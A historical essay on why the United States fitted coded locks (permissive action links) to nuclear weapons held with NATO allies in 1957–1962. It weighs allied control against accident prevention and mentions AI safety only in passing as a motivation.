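# Why the United States put coded locks on nuclear weapons: control of allies or prevention of accidents, and what follows for AI safety

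## American nuclear weapons with allied forces, 1957–1962

A permissive action link is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s to the weapons it kept in Europe, many of them at bases where allied crews manned the aircraft and missiles. Papers from 1961 and 1962 usually call the device a "permissive link".

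Accounts differ over what the locks were for. Some say Washington mainly wanted to keep West German, Turkish, Italian and other allied forces from using American warheads. Others say it wanted to prevent accidents, or that the president wanted firmer control over his own commanders. The answer also matters for AI safety, because people who want governments to adopt limits on AI systems can present those limits as protection against accidents or as a means of control.

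The warheads were in Europe largely because NATO had too few soldiers. The Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) dates the policy to late 1954, when the Eisenhower administration decided to make nuclear weapons available to NATO forces because the allies had missed their targets for conventional forces. Two years later, NATO adopted a strategy under which its supreme commander would count on tactical nuclear weapons from the start of a war. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified records, the launch and the prospect of Soviet long-range missiles led the United States to speed up its plans to place weapons in allied countries and train allied troops to use them. In Paris that December, NATO's heads of government agreed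 to stock warheads in Europe, "readily available for the defense of the Allies in case of need".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had worked out the division of labour a month earlier. The allies would build the storage sites, house the American detachments and guard the sites from outside, while the Americans would look after the warheads and release them to allied crews if war came and the order arrived. General Lauris Norstad, an American air force officer, held two commands. As NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, he allocated the weapons among the alliance's war plans, and as commander of American forces in Europe, he was responsible for their release. The Defense Department wanted the handover to be quick because it held that well-trained allied units should keep essentially the same readiness as American ones, and waiting for warheads made them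 less ready.

Most governments readily accepted the offer. West Germany and Italy raised no objections and did not ask when or how the weapons might be used, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. Turkey began receiving American bombs in February 1959 and Honest John rockets, which had a range of twelve miles, that May. France, however, would not accept the stockpile plan for forces on French soil unless it had primary control of the weapons, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the sharing debates of 1960.

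The agreements were vague about custody, which later caused trouble. A typical one made custody "the responsibility of the United States" without giving further detail. In a legal paper of 28 February 1961, the State Department conceded that the texts neither defined nor implied how the Americans would keep control. Its diplomats had negotiated them without knowing what happened at the bases. One official set out to visit sites in the summer of 1960 but got no further than Paris, where Norstad objected to the inspection. The Defense Department did not send the State Department the technical arrangements until 30 January 1961.

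### Custody, possession and transfer

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five civilians, responsible for making and keeping American nuclear weapons. The Commission's laboratories at Los Alamos in New Mexico and, later, Livermore in California designed them. Over the next fifteen years, presidents transferred most of the stockpile to the armed forces. According to a history that Sam Belk forwarded to the White House in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, the presidential directive for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left the Commission with less than a tenth of the weapons.

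Congress oversaw nuclear weapons through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. The committee could act on legislation and had a legal right to full and current information from the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department. Senator Clinton Anderson chaired it in 1960. Chet Holifield, a Democratic congressman from California who led its inquiries into the weapons in Europe, chaired it in 1961 and 1962.

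Section 92 of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act made it unlawful for any person, including a foreign government, to transfer or possess an atomic weapon except as the Act allowed. When Congress amended the Act in 1958 to help the allies, it loosened the rules on information, parts and materials but left the ban on finished weapons in place. The president could now supply a cooperating ally with non-nuclear parts of weapons systems. He could also supply nuclear material for making weapons, but only to a country that had already made "substantial progress" on its own weapons. The committee's staff, with Britain in mind, called this second provision a "do-it-yourself kit". The amendments also allowed the Defense Department to share more of the design information that allied crews needed for training. Every such agreement had to go before Congress for sixty days, during which the two Houses could veto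 it.

In 1958, Defense Department witnesses assured Congress that the nuclear components would stay apart from the aircraft or missile that was to carry them. Two years later, James Ramey, the executive director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, returned to that assurance in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. He thought the department was no longer honoring it.

Much of the dispute that followed was over terms. Officials spoke of "custody", while Section 92 uses the terms transfer and possession, and Ramey noted in a memorandum of June 1960 that the executive branch did not treat custody and possession as the same thing. Under the military's working rule, the United States had custody of a weapon if getting at it without authority would take an act of force. A single guard could satisfy that rule, because anyone who wanted the weapon would have to push past him.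 It was much less clear whether a single guard also gave the United States sole possession.

### Stored warheads, two keys and alert aircraft

The simplest arrangement normally stored warheads apart from their launchers, under American guard. It covered weapons that took hours to prepare anyway, such as the Honest John and Corporal missiles and the 8-inch howitzer, a heavy gun that could fire a nuclear shell. In a crisis, Norstad or another American commander of his rank could order troops to attach the warheads to the missiles, a step known as mating. Even then, the American custodian kept the nuclear capsule or, in newer designs, the arming plug, without which the weapon could not detonate. He would insert it only after verifying the order to fire.

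Some Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles had to stay on their launchers with warheads attached at all times, so the Americans kept the arming plugs and motor igniters and controlled the firing console. Here too, an ally who seized a missile would have lacked a part needed to use it.

The Americans gave up that safeguard with the Thor missiles in Britain and the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey, which were much larger weapons that could reach the Soviet Union. The Defense Department judged that removing a vital part and putting it back would delay a launch too long and might make the missile less safe. The warhead therefore sat on a missile that belonged to the host country, and control rested on two keys at the launch panel, one held by an American officer and the other by an officer of the host nation. Neither could launch alone if both kept to the procedure. The Defense Department maintained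 that the American's power to withhold his key amounted to full possession of the warhead. Anderson called it joint control, and the committee complained that it had learned of the scheme officially only by asking. A story also went around Washington that a visiting congressman had found the American key hanging on a control-room wall.

The third arrangement, Quick Reaction Alert, brought allied forces closest to a usable nuclear weapon. In January 1960 Norstad decided to keep part of NATO's strike force ready to leave at a few minutes' notice, and the order took effect in July. Each squadron from the allies he considered capable kept two aircraft on the runway with complete American bombs attached. The official history gives the required reaction time as fifteen minutes. An American custodian had to keep the bombs under his control until Norstad released them. No capsule had been removed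 and no second key was needed, so the custodian was the only barrier to an allied pilot taking off with a nuclear weapon.

Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described one such site on 21 February 1961 to Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who was reviewing NATO policy for the new administration. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, two F-84F fighter-bombers stood on continual alert, able to take off within five minutes. Four guards stood outside the fence around the planes, and one American serviceman inside it had custody of both bombs. An American officer waited beside a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Censors cut the nationality of the guards and pilots from the published text, but it still includes Wiesner's point that they could take off with the weapons on board if they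 chose to.

This is a note-taker's summary of one man's account, and the official history gives fifteen minutes rather than five. Otherwise it fits the Defense Department's own description of the alert, including the number of aircraft. Wiesner added that the American military was breaking the law, and that Holifield was "partly right". The Honest Johns in Turkey and the Thors in Britain seemed to him to be legal, though the committee did not concede this for the Thors.

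### Why the committee called custody fictional

Ramey first used the word "fiction" for a domestic arrangement, the division of custody between the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed forces. He probably had in mind practices such as the one described in Belk's attachment, in which military officers served from 1956 as the Commission's "custodians" of weapons that their own services held. By 1960 he was asking whether the government was applying the same fictions to foreign countries.

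In a note to Moscow in March 1960, the State Department affirmed that the United States retained exclusive custody of the warheads in NATO's stockpile, as American law required. The committee wrote to the secretary of state on 16 May that it was glad to hear the department agreed with it about the law. But it could not see how a warhead could be in exclusive American custody once it formed part of a weapon that another nation manned and operated. It cited the Thor and Jupiter missiles and certain exceptions to the normal storage of Honest John rockets.

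The disagreement had already surfaced over a British case. The Defense Department wanted to supply Genie, a nuclear air-to-air rocket, for British interceptors, but Genie came as a single unit, so the Americans could not hold back its nuclear component. At a hearing on 2 February 1960, Holifield allowed that a rocket on a parked aircraft might be in American custody, much like one in a storage bunker guarded by a soldier. He said that it was not in American custody "after the wheels are up", and that the president had no authority to release it before hostilities began. Anderson argued that exclusive American custody ended earlier, when the weapon was loaded onto an allied aircraft, and that if the government wanted joint custody it should ask Congress to change the law. The Defense and State Departments rejected both views, arguing that no transfer took place and that, if one did, it would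 happen only in the face of hostilities, when the president's constitutional powers would cover it.

A legal memorandum of January 1960, in the same set of committee papers as Ramey's essay, examined that defence. It defined a transfer as a physical move together with the taking over of possession or control. Under that definition, the transfer of a Genie could be dated either to when it was loaded or to take-off. On the president's powers, the memorandum cited the Supreme Court's steel-seizure case of 1952, in which Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. Special wartime powers would not yet apply, because the aircraft would carry the rockets in peacetime. Even so, the memorandum did not find the plan unlawful and called it no "open and shut case either way".

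The criticism that American custody was fictional was strongest where the Americans kept no physical part of the weapon themselves. A custodian who kept the arming plug for an Honest John warhead in his safe had real control over it. At the alert site that Wiesner described, the United States had formal custody of two bombs but only one man to enforce it. Committee members who toured the bases in late 1960 reached the same judgement. Holifield, writing to Kennedy in February for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), referred to a "fictional" system of custody. He called it "token custody" before a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). The committee's scientific consultants included Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who had been looking into a coded lock since 1960, and its report recommended permissive links for all the weapons in NATO Europe.

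### Chronology, 1958–1964

- 1958: Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act, giving allies more information and parts while keeping the ban on the transfer of finished weapons.
- July 1960: Norstad's order to put allied strike aircraft on Quick Reaction Alert with American bombs took effect.
- 15 February 1961: Holifield sent Kennedy the committee's report on the weapons in Europe.
- 31 August 1961: During the Berlin crisis Kennedy asked his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, for stronger control over nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, a request that appears in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, also stopped sending weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way, as the National Security Archive notes.
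- 6 June 1962: Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in NATO commands in National Security Action Memorandum 160. Max Rizzuto (2018), in *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160*, describes the plan as a crash programme of Wiesner's.
- 22 March 1963: The government gave the locks, by then "Project PAL", the highest national priority, according to President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection of official papers.
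- 10 August 1963: Officials took up a permissive link for Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States.
- 22 July 1964: The deputy secretary of defense wrote to Bundy about changes to the installation of the locks.

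## What a coded lock prevents and what it does not

Much of the dispute over the motive for the locks arises because "safety" had two meanings. In 1960 American officials used it to mean both keeping a bomb from exploding in a plane crash and keeping a pilot from dropping one without orders. When a paper from those years calls the lock a safety measure, the reader has to work out which meaning was intended.

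The Defense Department established the broad usage of "safety" in a directive of June 1960, which set four "safety standards". Weapons in accidents must not produce a nuclear explosion; nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon without a proper order; nobody may do so by mistake; and weapons must have adequate security. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report by Sandia Corporation, which ran one of the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories, reproduces these standards. It sorts "nuclear safety hazards" into equipment that fails on its own; equipment that fails because of fire, shock or stray current; human mistakes; and deliberate unauthorised acts. Its examples of deliberate acts include psychotic behaviour, enemy sabotage and the takeover of weapons deployed with allied forces.

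The word "accident" could also be defined broadly. The definition Sandia used in 1961 covered the loss of a weapon, serious damage to it, an explosion, radioactive contamination and danger to the public. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) gives a broader official definition, which also includes an unauthorised launch by American or allied forces and the seizure or theft of a weapon. Under that definition, an allied squadron's theft of an American bomb would count as a nuclear weapons accident.

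### Use control and detonation safety

An accident, in the plain sense, is a detonation or launch that nobody intended. Unauthorised use is a detonation or launch that someone intends but has no authority to carry out. Sandia worried that crews might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion nearby for the start of a war and fire their own weapons. That would be unauthorised use, because the crew meant to fire.

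Seizure occurs when a host government, a faction of its army, or an enemy takes a weapon by force. It is separate from detonation, since the people who take a bomb may be unable to arm it. The Department of Energy's glossary entry *Deliberate Unauthorized Use (DUU)* blurs this distinction by counting theft itself as unauthorised use.

Detonation safety means preventing a weapon from exploding by accident, for instance in a crash, a fire or an electrical fault. Use control means preventing people from detonating a weapon without authority. Sandia National Laboratories links safety with "abnormal" environments and use control with "malevolent" ones.

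The Department of Defense's handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* also defines use control to include measures that make authorised use easier, so a bomb welded shut would not qualify. The definition in the Department of Energy's *Use Control* includes measures that only delay an unauthorised detonation, which can be enough if the delay gives troops time to recover the weapon. The handbook's wider term, "nuclear weapons system safety", still covers both accidents and unauthorised actions, so some of the ambiguity of 1960 remains.

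Engineers handle accidental detonation and unauthorized use differently. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, drew on three decades of work on S2C (safety, security and control). He defined detonation safety as the probability of a nuclear detonation from spontaneous or accidental causes. He framed use control similarly, as the probability that an adversary could set off a weapon once the guards and fences had failed. But he thought that no meaningful number could be put on it, because it depends on who the adversary is. An adversary may also study the weapon's wiring, so designers work through attack scenarios.

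### Why a weapon must always work and never go off

According to the Department of Defense handbook, insiders use the term "always/never rule" for the requirement that a nuclear weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) classifies "always" as reliability and "never" as safety.

The rule was easier to keep with early bombs. Their nuclear material sat in a separate capsule, and without the capsule no crash or fire could cause a nuclear explosion. In the mid-1950s designers turned to the sealed pit, in which the nuclear material stays permanently inside a shell of high explosive. Sealed-pit weapons used the material more efficiently, needed little upkeep and could stand ready for use within minutes. Stevens notes that protection against accidents had been absolute until then, but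 designers could now only make an accidental nuclear explosion unlikely. The change also weakened control over people, because a crew on alert now had a complete weapon. Stevens dates serious concern with use control to the late 1950s, when the risks of deploying American weapons with other NATO nations became clear.

In practice, "always" and "never" each allowed a small chance of failure. Los Alamos at first wanted no more than two duds in 100,000 uses, but in the 1950s a joint committee settled for one in 100. Stevens reports that for the earliest sealed-pit weapons, the Defense Department limited the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. On paper at least, the military accepted a much higher chance of a dud than of an accidental detonation.

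A coded lock helps with the "never" side of the rule by adding a condition that someone must meet before the weapon will fire, but every added condition is another way for a properly ordered weapon to fail. In the memorandum of 29 May 1962 attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Wiesner assured Kennedy that the lock itself was simple enough to leave the weapon's inherent reliability intact. The greater difficulty was getting the number from headquarters, without which the weapon would not work. Wiesner called this "a communication and management problem".

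Sandia had raised the same difficulty the year before, reporting that any judgement on coded control had to account for how reliable and vulnerable the communications were. It also warned that such a system might let an enemy disable a large part of the American arsenal. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) says that the armed forces strongly opposed the locks, partly because they worried about reliability and partly because they resented the suggestion that American soldiers could not be trusted.

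A gain in safety does not require an equal loss of readiness. Sandia argued that careful design could make weapons a good deal safer while reducing readiness only slightly, and that a safer weapon might even make a higher state of alert tolerable. A lock that opens quickly, with the code kept close at hand, hardly affects readiness, but it also leaves more people able to open it.

### The two devices of 1962 and who held the number

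Wiesner's memorandum described two devices. The Atomic Energy Commission recommended one of them, an electromechanical lock, for most aircraft bombs and for the warheads of longer-range missiles. This lock was a switch that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Sandia's 1961 report had recommended remotely operated coded switches of this general kind in critical circuits inside the bomb or warhead.

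Bombs that could not easily take the electromechanical lock would get a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap, which covered the socket for the arming plug. The plugs would go into safes that could destroy their contents, as would the plugs for the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles and the 8-inch shell. Wiesner had no hardware to propose for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon that might be deployed far forward.

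A lock restrains only people who do not have the number, so the effect of either device depended on who had the number. Wiesner wrote that it could be held "at any echelon of command". If the American custodian at the site had it, the lock restrained the allied pilots and missile crews around him but not the custodian. If Norstad's headquarters had it, custodians and local commanders, both American and allied, would have to wait for Norstad. To restrain Norstad as well, the number would have to be kept in Washington.

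Readiness fell as the number was held higher in the chain of command, because more headquarters and radio links had to survive for it to get through. Wiesner told Kennedy that in an emergency, higher command could release the number to the custodian in the field, which would return readiness and control to what they had been before the locks. Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links* (1999) quotes a later expert on the same dilemma: codes spread too widely weaken control, but codes kept in too few places may not survive an attack. Later combination locks made it possible for two people to each know half the number.

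### Six cases

The table lists six ways a weapon might go off without a proper order or fall into the wrong hands, and shows whether the lock would prevent each one. Each entry applies to a lock that is closed when the incident begins.

| Case | Does the lock help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A bomber crashes and burns | Hardly. Heat or impact can set off the high explosive without any signal passing through the lock. | A design that gives no nuclear yield if the explosive goes off at one point; explosive that resists heat and shock; vital parts that fail early in a fire and leave the weapon dead |
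| An electrical fault sends current into the arming circuit | A little, if the lock's open switch lies in the path of the current and still works. | Switches that respond only to a signal no fault is likely to imitate; sensors that keep the weapon unarmed until it moves as it would in real use |
| A deranged custodian lacks the number | Yes. He can reach the weapon but cannot arm it. | A rule that nobody approaches a weapon alone; screening of personnel |
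| A deranged custodian has the number | No. | The same rule and screening; a number split between two people; a number held at higher headquarters |
| An allied unit takes off without orders | Yes, if it lacks the number. The aircraft leaves, but the crew cannot arm the bomb. | Bombs stored apart from aircraft; arming plugs in American hands; a stronger guard |
| An American commander is about to be overrun | It stops him from firing if his superiors hold the number. It does not stop the enemy from taking the weapon. | Early withdrawal; a means of wrecking the weapon without a nuclear explosion; dependable communications |

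In a crash, a sealed-pit weapon can produce a nuclear explosion in two ways. First, fire or impact may set off the high explosive at a single point. Whether a nuclear yield follows depends on the design of the core, and the usual limit for a safe design is a yield equal to four pounds of TNT. Second, stray current may pass through the arming and firing system and set off the detonators as in normal use. A coded switch can interrupt the current, but it cannot prevent fire or impact from setting off the explosive or stop a burning weapon from scattering plutonium.

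The lock might not have stopped even stray current. Donnell describes tests, made after the accidents of the 1960s, in which cables, circuit boards and switches behaved unpredictably under crash conditions and let current through. Sandia concluded that hardware might fail in an accident unless designers had built it to withstand one. A switch that would stop a thief at an airfield might melt or short-circuit in burning jet fuel. According to the National Security Archive (2022), an ordinary arm/safe switch left on "safe" prevented a detonation in the crash at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961.

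The best evidence that coded locks helped prevent accidents is a remark in Sandia's 1961 report that the measures recommended against deliberate acts, including coded control, would "also be effective against accidental actions". The report classes accidental actions as human mistakes, such as testing a faulty weapon with improvised equipment or brushing against a switch. The claim is believable for these mistakes, since a technician who bumps a switch is unlikely to enter the right code as well. For fires and crashes, the report recommended other measures, including a ban on fire-sensitive components in critical safety circuits and further work on parts that disable themselves. The lock helped prevent accidents by keeping one more circuit open, which mattered most when the cause was human error.

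The lock did much more against intentional acts. Wiesner expected it to give "further and probably decisive protection against individual psychotics", though the two custodians in the table show how much that depended on where the number was kept. With a lock on the bomb, an allied pilot who took off from an alert site past the lone American guard would not have been able to arm it. Wiesner was more cautious about a weapon seized by an organised group or a foreign power, which might have time to work on it. He told Kennedy that full protection against that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

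The commander about to be overrun is the hardest case, because "always" and "never" conflict. A lock whose code is kept elsewhere helps his superiors if they want him to hold back, but if they want him to fire, it will prevent him from doing so unless the code reaches him. In either case the enemy may capture the weapon, so Sandia recommended looking for quick ways to wreck one without a nuclear explosion. But this measure against seizure could have made an accident more likely. In 1960 Los Alamos studied whether one exploding weapon could set off others beside it, a problem its scientists called "POPCORN", and the National Security Archive lists emergency destruction among the possible triggers.

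### Motive, argument and effect

The lock works mainly against people, which is some evidence that its buyers were mainly worried about people, but only weak evidence. Officials can buy a device for a purpose it serves badly, and it can be useful in ways that nobody bought it for. Wiesner treated the lock's purpose as a separate question from its hardware. He listed four objectives that a lock might serve, from stopping a lone madman to defeating seizure, and said that he had not tried to meet any one of them. The choice among them was Kennedy's to make on policy grounds.

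The best evidence of why officials wanted coded locks is what they wrote to one another before the decision, together with choices that make sense for one motive but not the others. If they mainly feared the allies, the locks should have gone first to weapons in allied hands, with less urgency about American units. If they mainly feared accidents, the locks should have gone first to the weapons that were flown or moved most, whoever held them, and the same programme should have funded protection against fire and stray current. If they were worried about American commanders, American weapons should have had locks too, with the codes held by those commanders' superiors.

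The argument for a device is what its supporters told the people whose money or consent they needed. Testimony, letters and briefings are evidence of it, and they are most revealing when the same person gives different reasons to different audiences. An argument can be sincere, but it can also be chosen to suit its listeners, sometimes badly. The National Security Archive recounts that Sandia's staff once promoted sensors that guard against handling errors as "goofproofers", and air force officers replied bluntly that they had no "goof off" personnel. Bellovin says that the generals accepted the locks because they could now place tactical weapons near the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. If he is right, that explains how the locks won military support, but not why civilians had been pressing for them.

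The relevant evidence for what a coded lock changes once it is in place is engineering tests, accident reports, and records of which weapons had locks and who held the codes, not speeches. A lock that stopped a technician's mistake would have prevented an accident even if everyone who voted for it had been thinking of a coup in Turkey.

In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a 1958 study for the research organisation RAND, Iklé proposed locks and more sensors to detect whether a weapon was really in use. The study covers both accidents and deliberate unauthorised use, so it can support either as the reason for the locks. Donnell's history points more clearly to deliberate acts. He writes that the early changes to sealed-pit weapons were minor and that most were meant to prevent unauthorised use by an adversary or an insider. But he was writing half a century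 later and does not single out the locks.

In April 1962, about six weeks before Kennedy's order, the Atomic Energy Commission's Division of Military Application asked Sandia to fit the Jupiter warhead with a "permissive device to prevent unauthorized detonation", according to Sandia National Laboratories' *History of Mk49 Warhead*. The word "unauthorized" is a much better clue to the motive than "safety" would have been, but it doesn't show whether the division had in mind the Italian and Turkish crews, the American officers with the second key, or both.

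## The evidence that the locks were aimed at allies

The allied-control reading holds that the United States adopted the first locks mainly to keep allied forces from using American weapons. Steven Bellovin, the computer scientist whose slides of 2004 came up earlier, holds this view. Chet Holifield gave much the same account in 1962, when he explained why his committee had asked for the locks. The case comes down to four claims:

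- The proposal for locks came out of an inspection of how the Americans kept custody of their weapons at allied bases.
- The people who pressed for the locks named allied countries as the source of the danger.
- They wanted locks only on weapons that allies could reach.
- Officials in the executive branch planned on the same basis and treated the weapons meant for allied forces as the ones that needed more protection.

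Documents support each claim, but they come from people with different worries, not all of whom had a say in Kennedy's decision.

### The tour of late 1960

In November and December 1960, Holifield, other members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and one of the atomic energy commissioners visited at least fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. At a closed hearing on 18 September 1962, Holifield described how the tour led to the locks (*Executive Session*, 1962). The witness was General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who was about to become Supreme Allied Commander Europe.

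According to Holifield, the members worried about token custody partly because some allied governments were unstable or had Communists in them, which added to the risk of espionage and sabotage. Agnew then suggested an electronic device with "a master control held by our own people", in case someone seized the weapons or there was a "Colonel's Revolt". When the members got home, they took the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories started work and promised quick results.

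Holifield was speaking almost two years after the tour. The report he sent to Kennedy in February 1961 supports his main point, because it recommended electronic devices to improve custody as well as command and control. Agnew's part depends on Holifield's memory, and Holifield's account is not quite consistent. Earlier in the hearing, he said that in 1960 the committee asked Agnew and a second consultant, John Foster, to look into the possible use of permissive links. If so, some members may have known of the idea before Agnew raised it with them.

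The lock also had origins outside the committee. Iklé had proposed locks in 1958. According to the State Department's record of the meeting of 21 February 1961, Marvin Stern, a Defense Department research official, traced the device to concern about command and control in the United States, then suggested applying the same principles in NATO Europe. So the tour helps to explain why the lock came to Kennedy as a recommendation about weapons in Europe, but it does not show that anyone invented the lock with allies in mind.

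### What the sponsors said they feared

Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee had wanted the locks for selective use, "not from the standpoint of the fail safe type of thing". He wanted them to protect against saboteurs and spies and to keep control in American hands, even when a missile was in a friendly country.

In 1962, engineers used "fail safe" for equipment that becomes harmless when it breaks, and the air force had used it for the procedure by which bombers turned back short of their targets unless they received a further order. Holifield did not explain which he meant, but in either sense he was separating the lock's purpose from preventing malfunctions or a war begun by mistake. He was still concerned about accidents, which he had warned about in his letter to Kennedy.

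A saboteur or a rebellious colonel threatens an allied government as well as the United States. Holifield's examples suggest that he feared an ally losing control of its forces more than an allied government deciding to fire American weapons.

In April 1962 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission sent a team to ten facilities used by allied forces, with two State Department officials as observers. One of the officials wrote *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962) five months before the hearing. He concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves to the mated weapons" whenever they thought it necessary, and that the United States had no effective plan to stop them. He thought the main risk was that an allied force would seize or use a weapon deliberately and prematurely during a serious crisis with the Soviet Union in which the allies disagreed about what to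 do.

The observer saw the locks as part of the remedy. Until they were in place, he wanted the air force's custodians to become real guards, and he wanted a device, controlled only by Americans, that would stop the aircraft from taking off. He also wanted temporary equipment for quickly destroying the Jupiter missiles' launch consoles.

This is better evidence of opinion before Kennedy's order than Holifield's testimony, which came three months after it. Holifield also had a reason to emphasize allies that September, because he wanted Lemnitzer's support against putting locks on American-held weapons. But he is unlikely to have invented the concern about allies to win that support. He was speaking in secret and told Lemnitzer that the committee had sought no publicity on the subject. He and his colleagues had been complaining about custody at allied bases since early 1960, well before the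 disagreement about American-held weapons arose.

Kennedy's own officials also connected the lock with custody. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records a meeting on 1 May 1962, five weeks before Kennedy signed the order, at which Bundy and others briefed senior members of the committee. John Conway, of the committee's staff, asked whether the administration would make public its idea of custody for aircraft on Quick Reaction Alert. The officials replied that it had done so in general terms, and that more detail would be undesirable at least until the permissive link had made American custody more effective. They were treating the lock as a remedy for the arrangement that had troubled the committee most.

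### The objection to locking American-held weapons

By September 1962, the administration was asking Congress for an extra $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks. Holifield supported Kennedy's decision to install them but complained that the executive branch had gone further than the committee expected. He saw no need for locks on weapons under sole American control, including those on American ships, because the locks might obstruct or delay an operation.

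Lemnitzer agreed. He said the Joint Chiefs understood the purpose of the permissive link and accepted that it was useful in certain areas. They worried about installing it too fast elsewhere, or at all, on weapons that only American forces could reach. He wanted to prevent misuse "by other nationals" without leaving American commanders with weapons that would not work if a headquarters was destroyed or communications failed. He warned that a device rushed into service could in effect disarm the United States. Holifield was glad to hear this, and recalled that one base had depended on commercial and local telephone lines to communicate with Norstad in Paris.

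This exchange is strong evidence that preventing accidents was not Holifield's main reason for wanting locks. He was content to leave a warhead on an American ship unlocked, although it could burn or suffer an electrical fault just as one at an Italian base could. The difference was that no Italian officer could take the ship's warhead. The exchange is also evidence that distrust of American officers was not his main reason, because a lock on the ship would have restrained them too.

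Holifield's reasons are weaker evidence of why the administration wanted locks. He objected because Kennedy's officials wanted to lock more weapons than he did, so their reasons can't have been exactly the same as his.

Lemnitzer and his colleagues had not been early supporters of the locks either. *Atomic Stockpiles* (Pender 1961), written by a State Department lawyer in July 1961, describes a paper that the Joint Chiefs had written that spring. The Chiefs had concluded that the stockpile programme was in good order and needed no changes, and they were suspicious of anything that might let someone bypass the established chain of command. By September 1962 Lemnitzer accepted a lock to guard against foreigners but still resisted one on purely American weapons. A lock on an allied aircraft did not imply that American officers were untrustworthy, so his position may show which argument for the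 lock the generals could accept, more than why anyone had proposed it.

### The halt in deliveries and the Partridge report

Kennedy's government began treating weapons for allied forces differently within months of taking office. On 7 February 1961 the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Kennedy that the Commission would hold off on carrying out Eisenhower's last, three-week-old order to disperse weapons so that the new president could review it. Dispersal meant moving weapons from national depots to military sites at home and abroad.

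The Defense Department's history gives two reasons for the delay. The Commission doubted that it was wise to keep sending weapons abroad, especially to Western Europe. It also thought that moving weapons from its own depots to sites beside military bases was eroding civilian control, which was a complaint about the American armed forces, not allies.

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, treated the two complaints separately. In a letter of 11 April he agreed that no more weapons should go out to support allied forces until the government had settled its policy. He wanted everything else to proceed, including weapons for American forces in Britain and Western Europe, and he denied that moving weapons into military custody weakened civilian control. Kennedy approved the plan on 20 May, on condition that no more weapons went out to support allied forces.

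An American squadron in Europe could therefore keep receiving new bombs while an allied squadron beside it could not. We would expect this pattern if the aim was to control allies, but the stated reason was different. Kennedy wanted studies of NATO strategy, with recommendations, before he let the deliveries resume. His administration was moving away from massive nuclear retaliation and towards "flexible response", and reconsidering how many nuclear weapons NATO needed. In April it had also decided not to provide allies with nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles beyond those already promised, unless further studies justified them. None of these decisions required the government to suspect its allies of planning to steal a bomb.

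The Partridge report of autumn 1961 is more direct evidence. It came from General Earle Partridge's task force on command and control, which took up Kennedy's August 1961 request for stronger control over the weapons in Europe. Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent Kennedy a preliminary account of the task force's findings on 31 October, in the memorandum *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*. The task force considered the safeguards adequate against accidental nuclear detonation and against the seizure of weapons meant for American forces. But it recommended stronger custody procedures to guard against the seizure of weapons meant for other NATO forces.

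According to a summary of the memorandum in OpEd News' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, the report also endorsed permissive links to strengthen controls against unauthorised use. It recommended that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department give priority to developing and producing them.

Seven months before Kennedy's order, a group working at his request saw a definite problem with weapons meant for allies but no pressing problem with accidents. This is some of the best evidence from inside the executive branch for the allied-control reading, but it has weaknesses. Rusk's sentence can be read as finding the accident safeguards adequate only for weapons meant for American forces. According to OpEd News's summary, he also advised Kennedy that the task force had not concentrated on weapons security and that the Defense Department should look into it further. The same report noted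 an order, which was meant to restrain others besides allied crews, that forbade commanders to fire nuclear weapons without specific authority from the American command in Europe.

The decision to resume deliveries further complicates the evidence. At the White House briefing of 1 May 1962, Gilpatric said that about 500 warheads had gone to Europe for allied forces before the halt, and that the total would rise to roughly 1,580 by 1 July. Kennedy attached conditions, including top priority for installing permissive links in the Jupiter missiles, with other weapons to follow, and a temporary ban on warheads for Turkish strike aircraft.

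Putting the Jupiters first fits a fear of allied use, because their warheads were already on missiles at allied bases. But when Holifield asked about the links, Gilpatric replied that the deliveries would go ahead before the links were installed. He argued that the United States had encouraged its allies to acquire the aircraft and missiles, and could be accused of bad faith if it now refused them warheads. Senator Henry Jackson objected that this was proliferation rather than dispersal.

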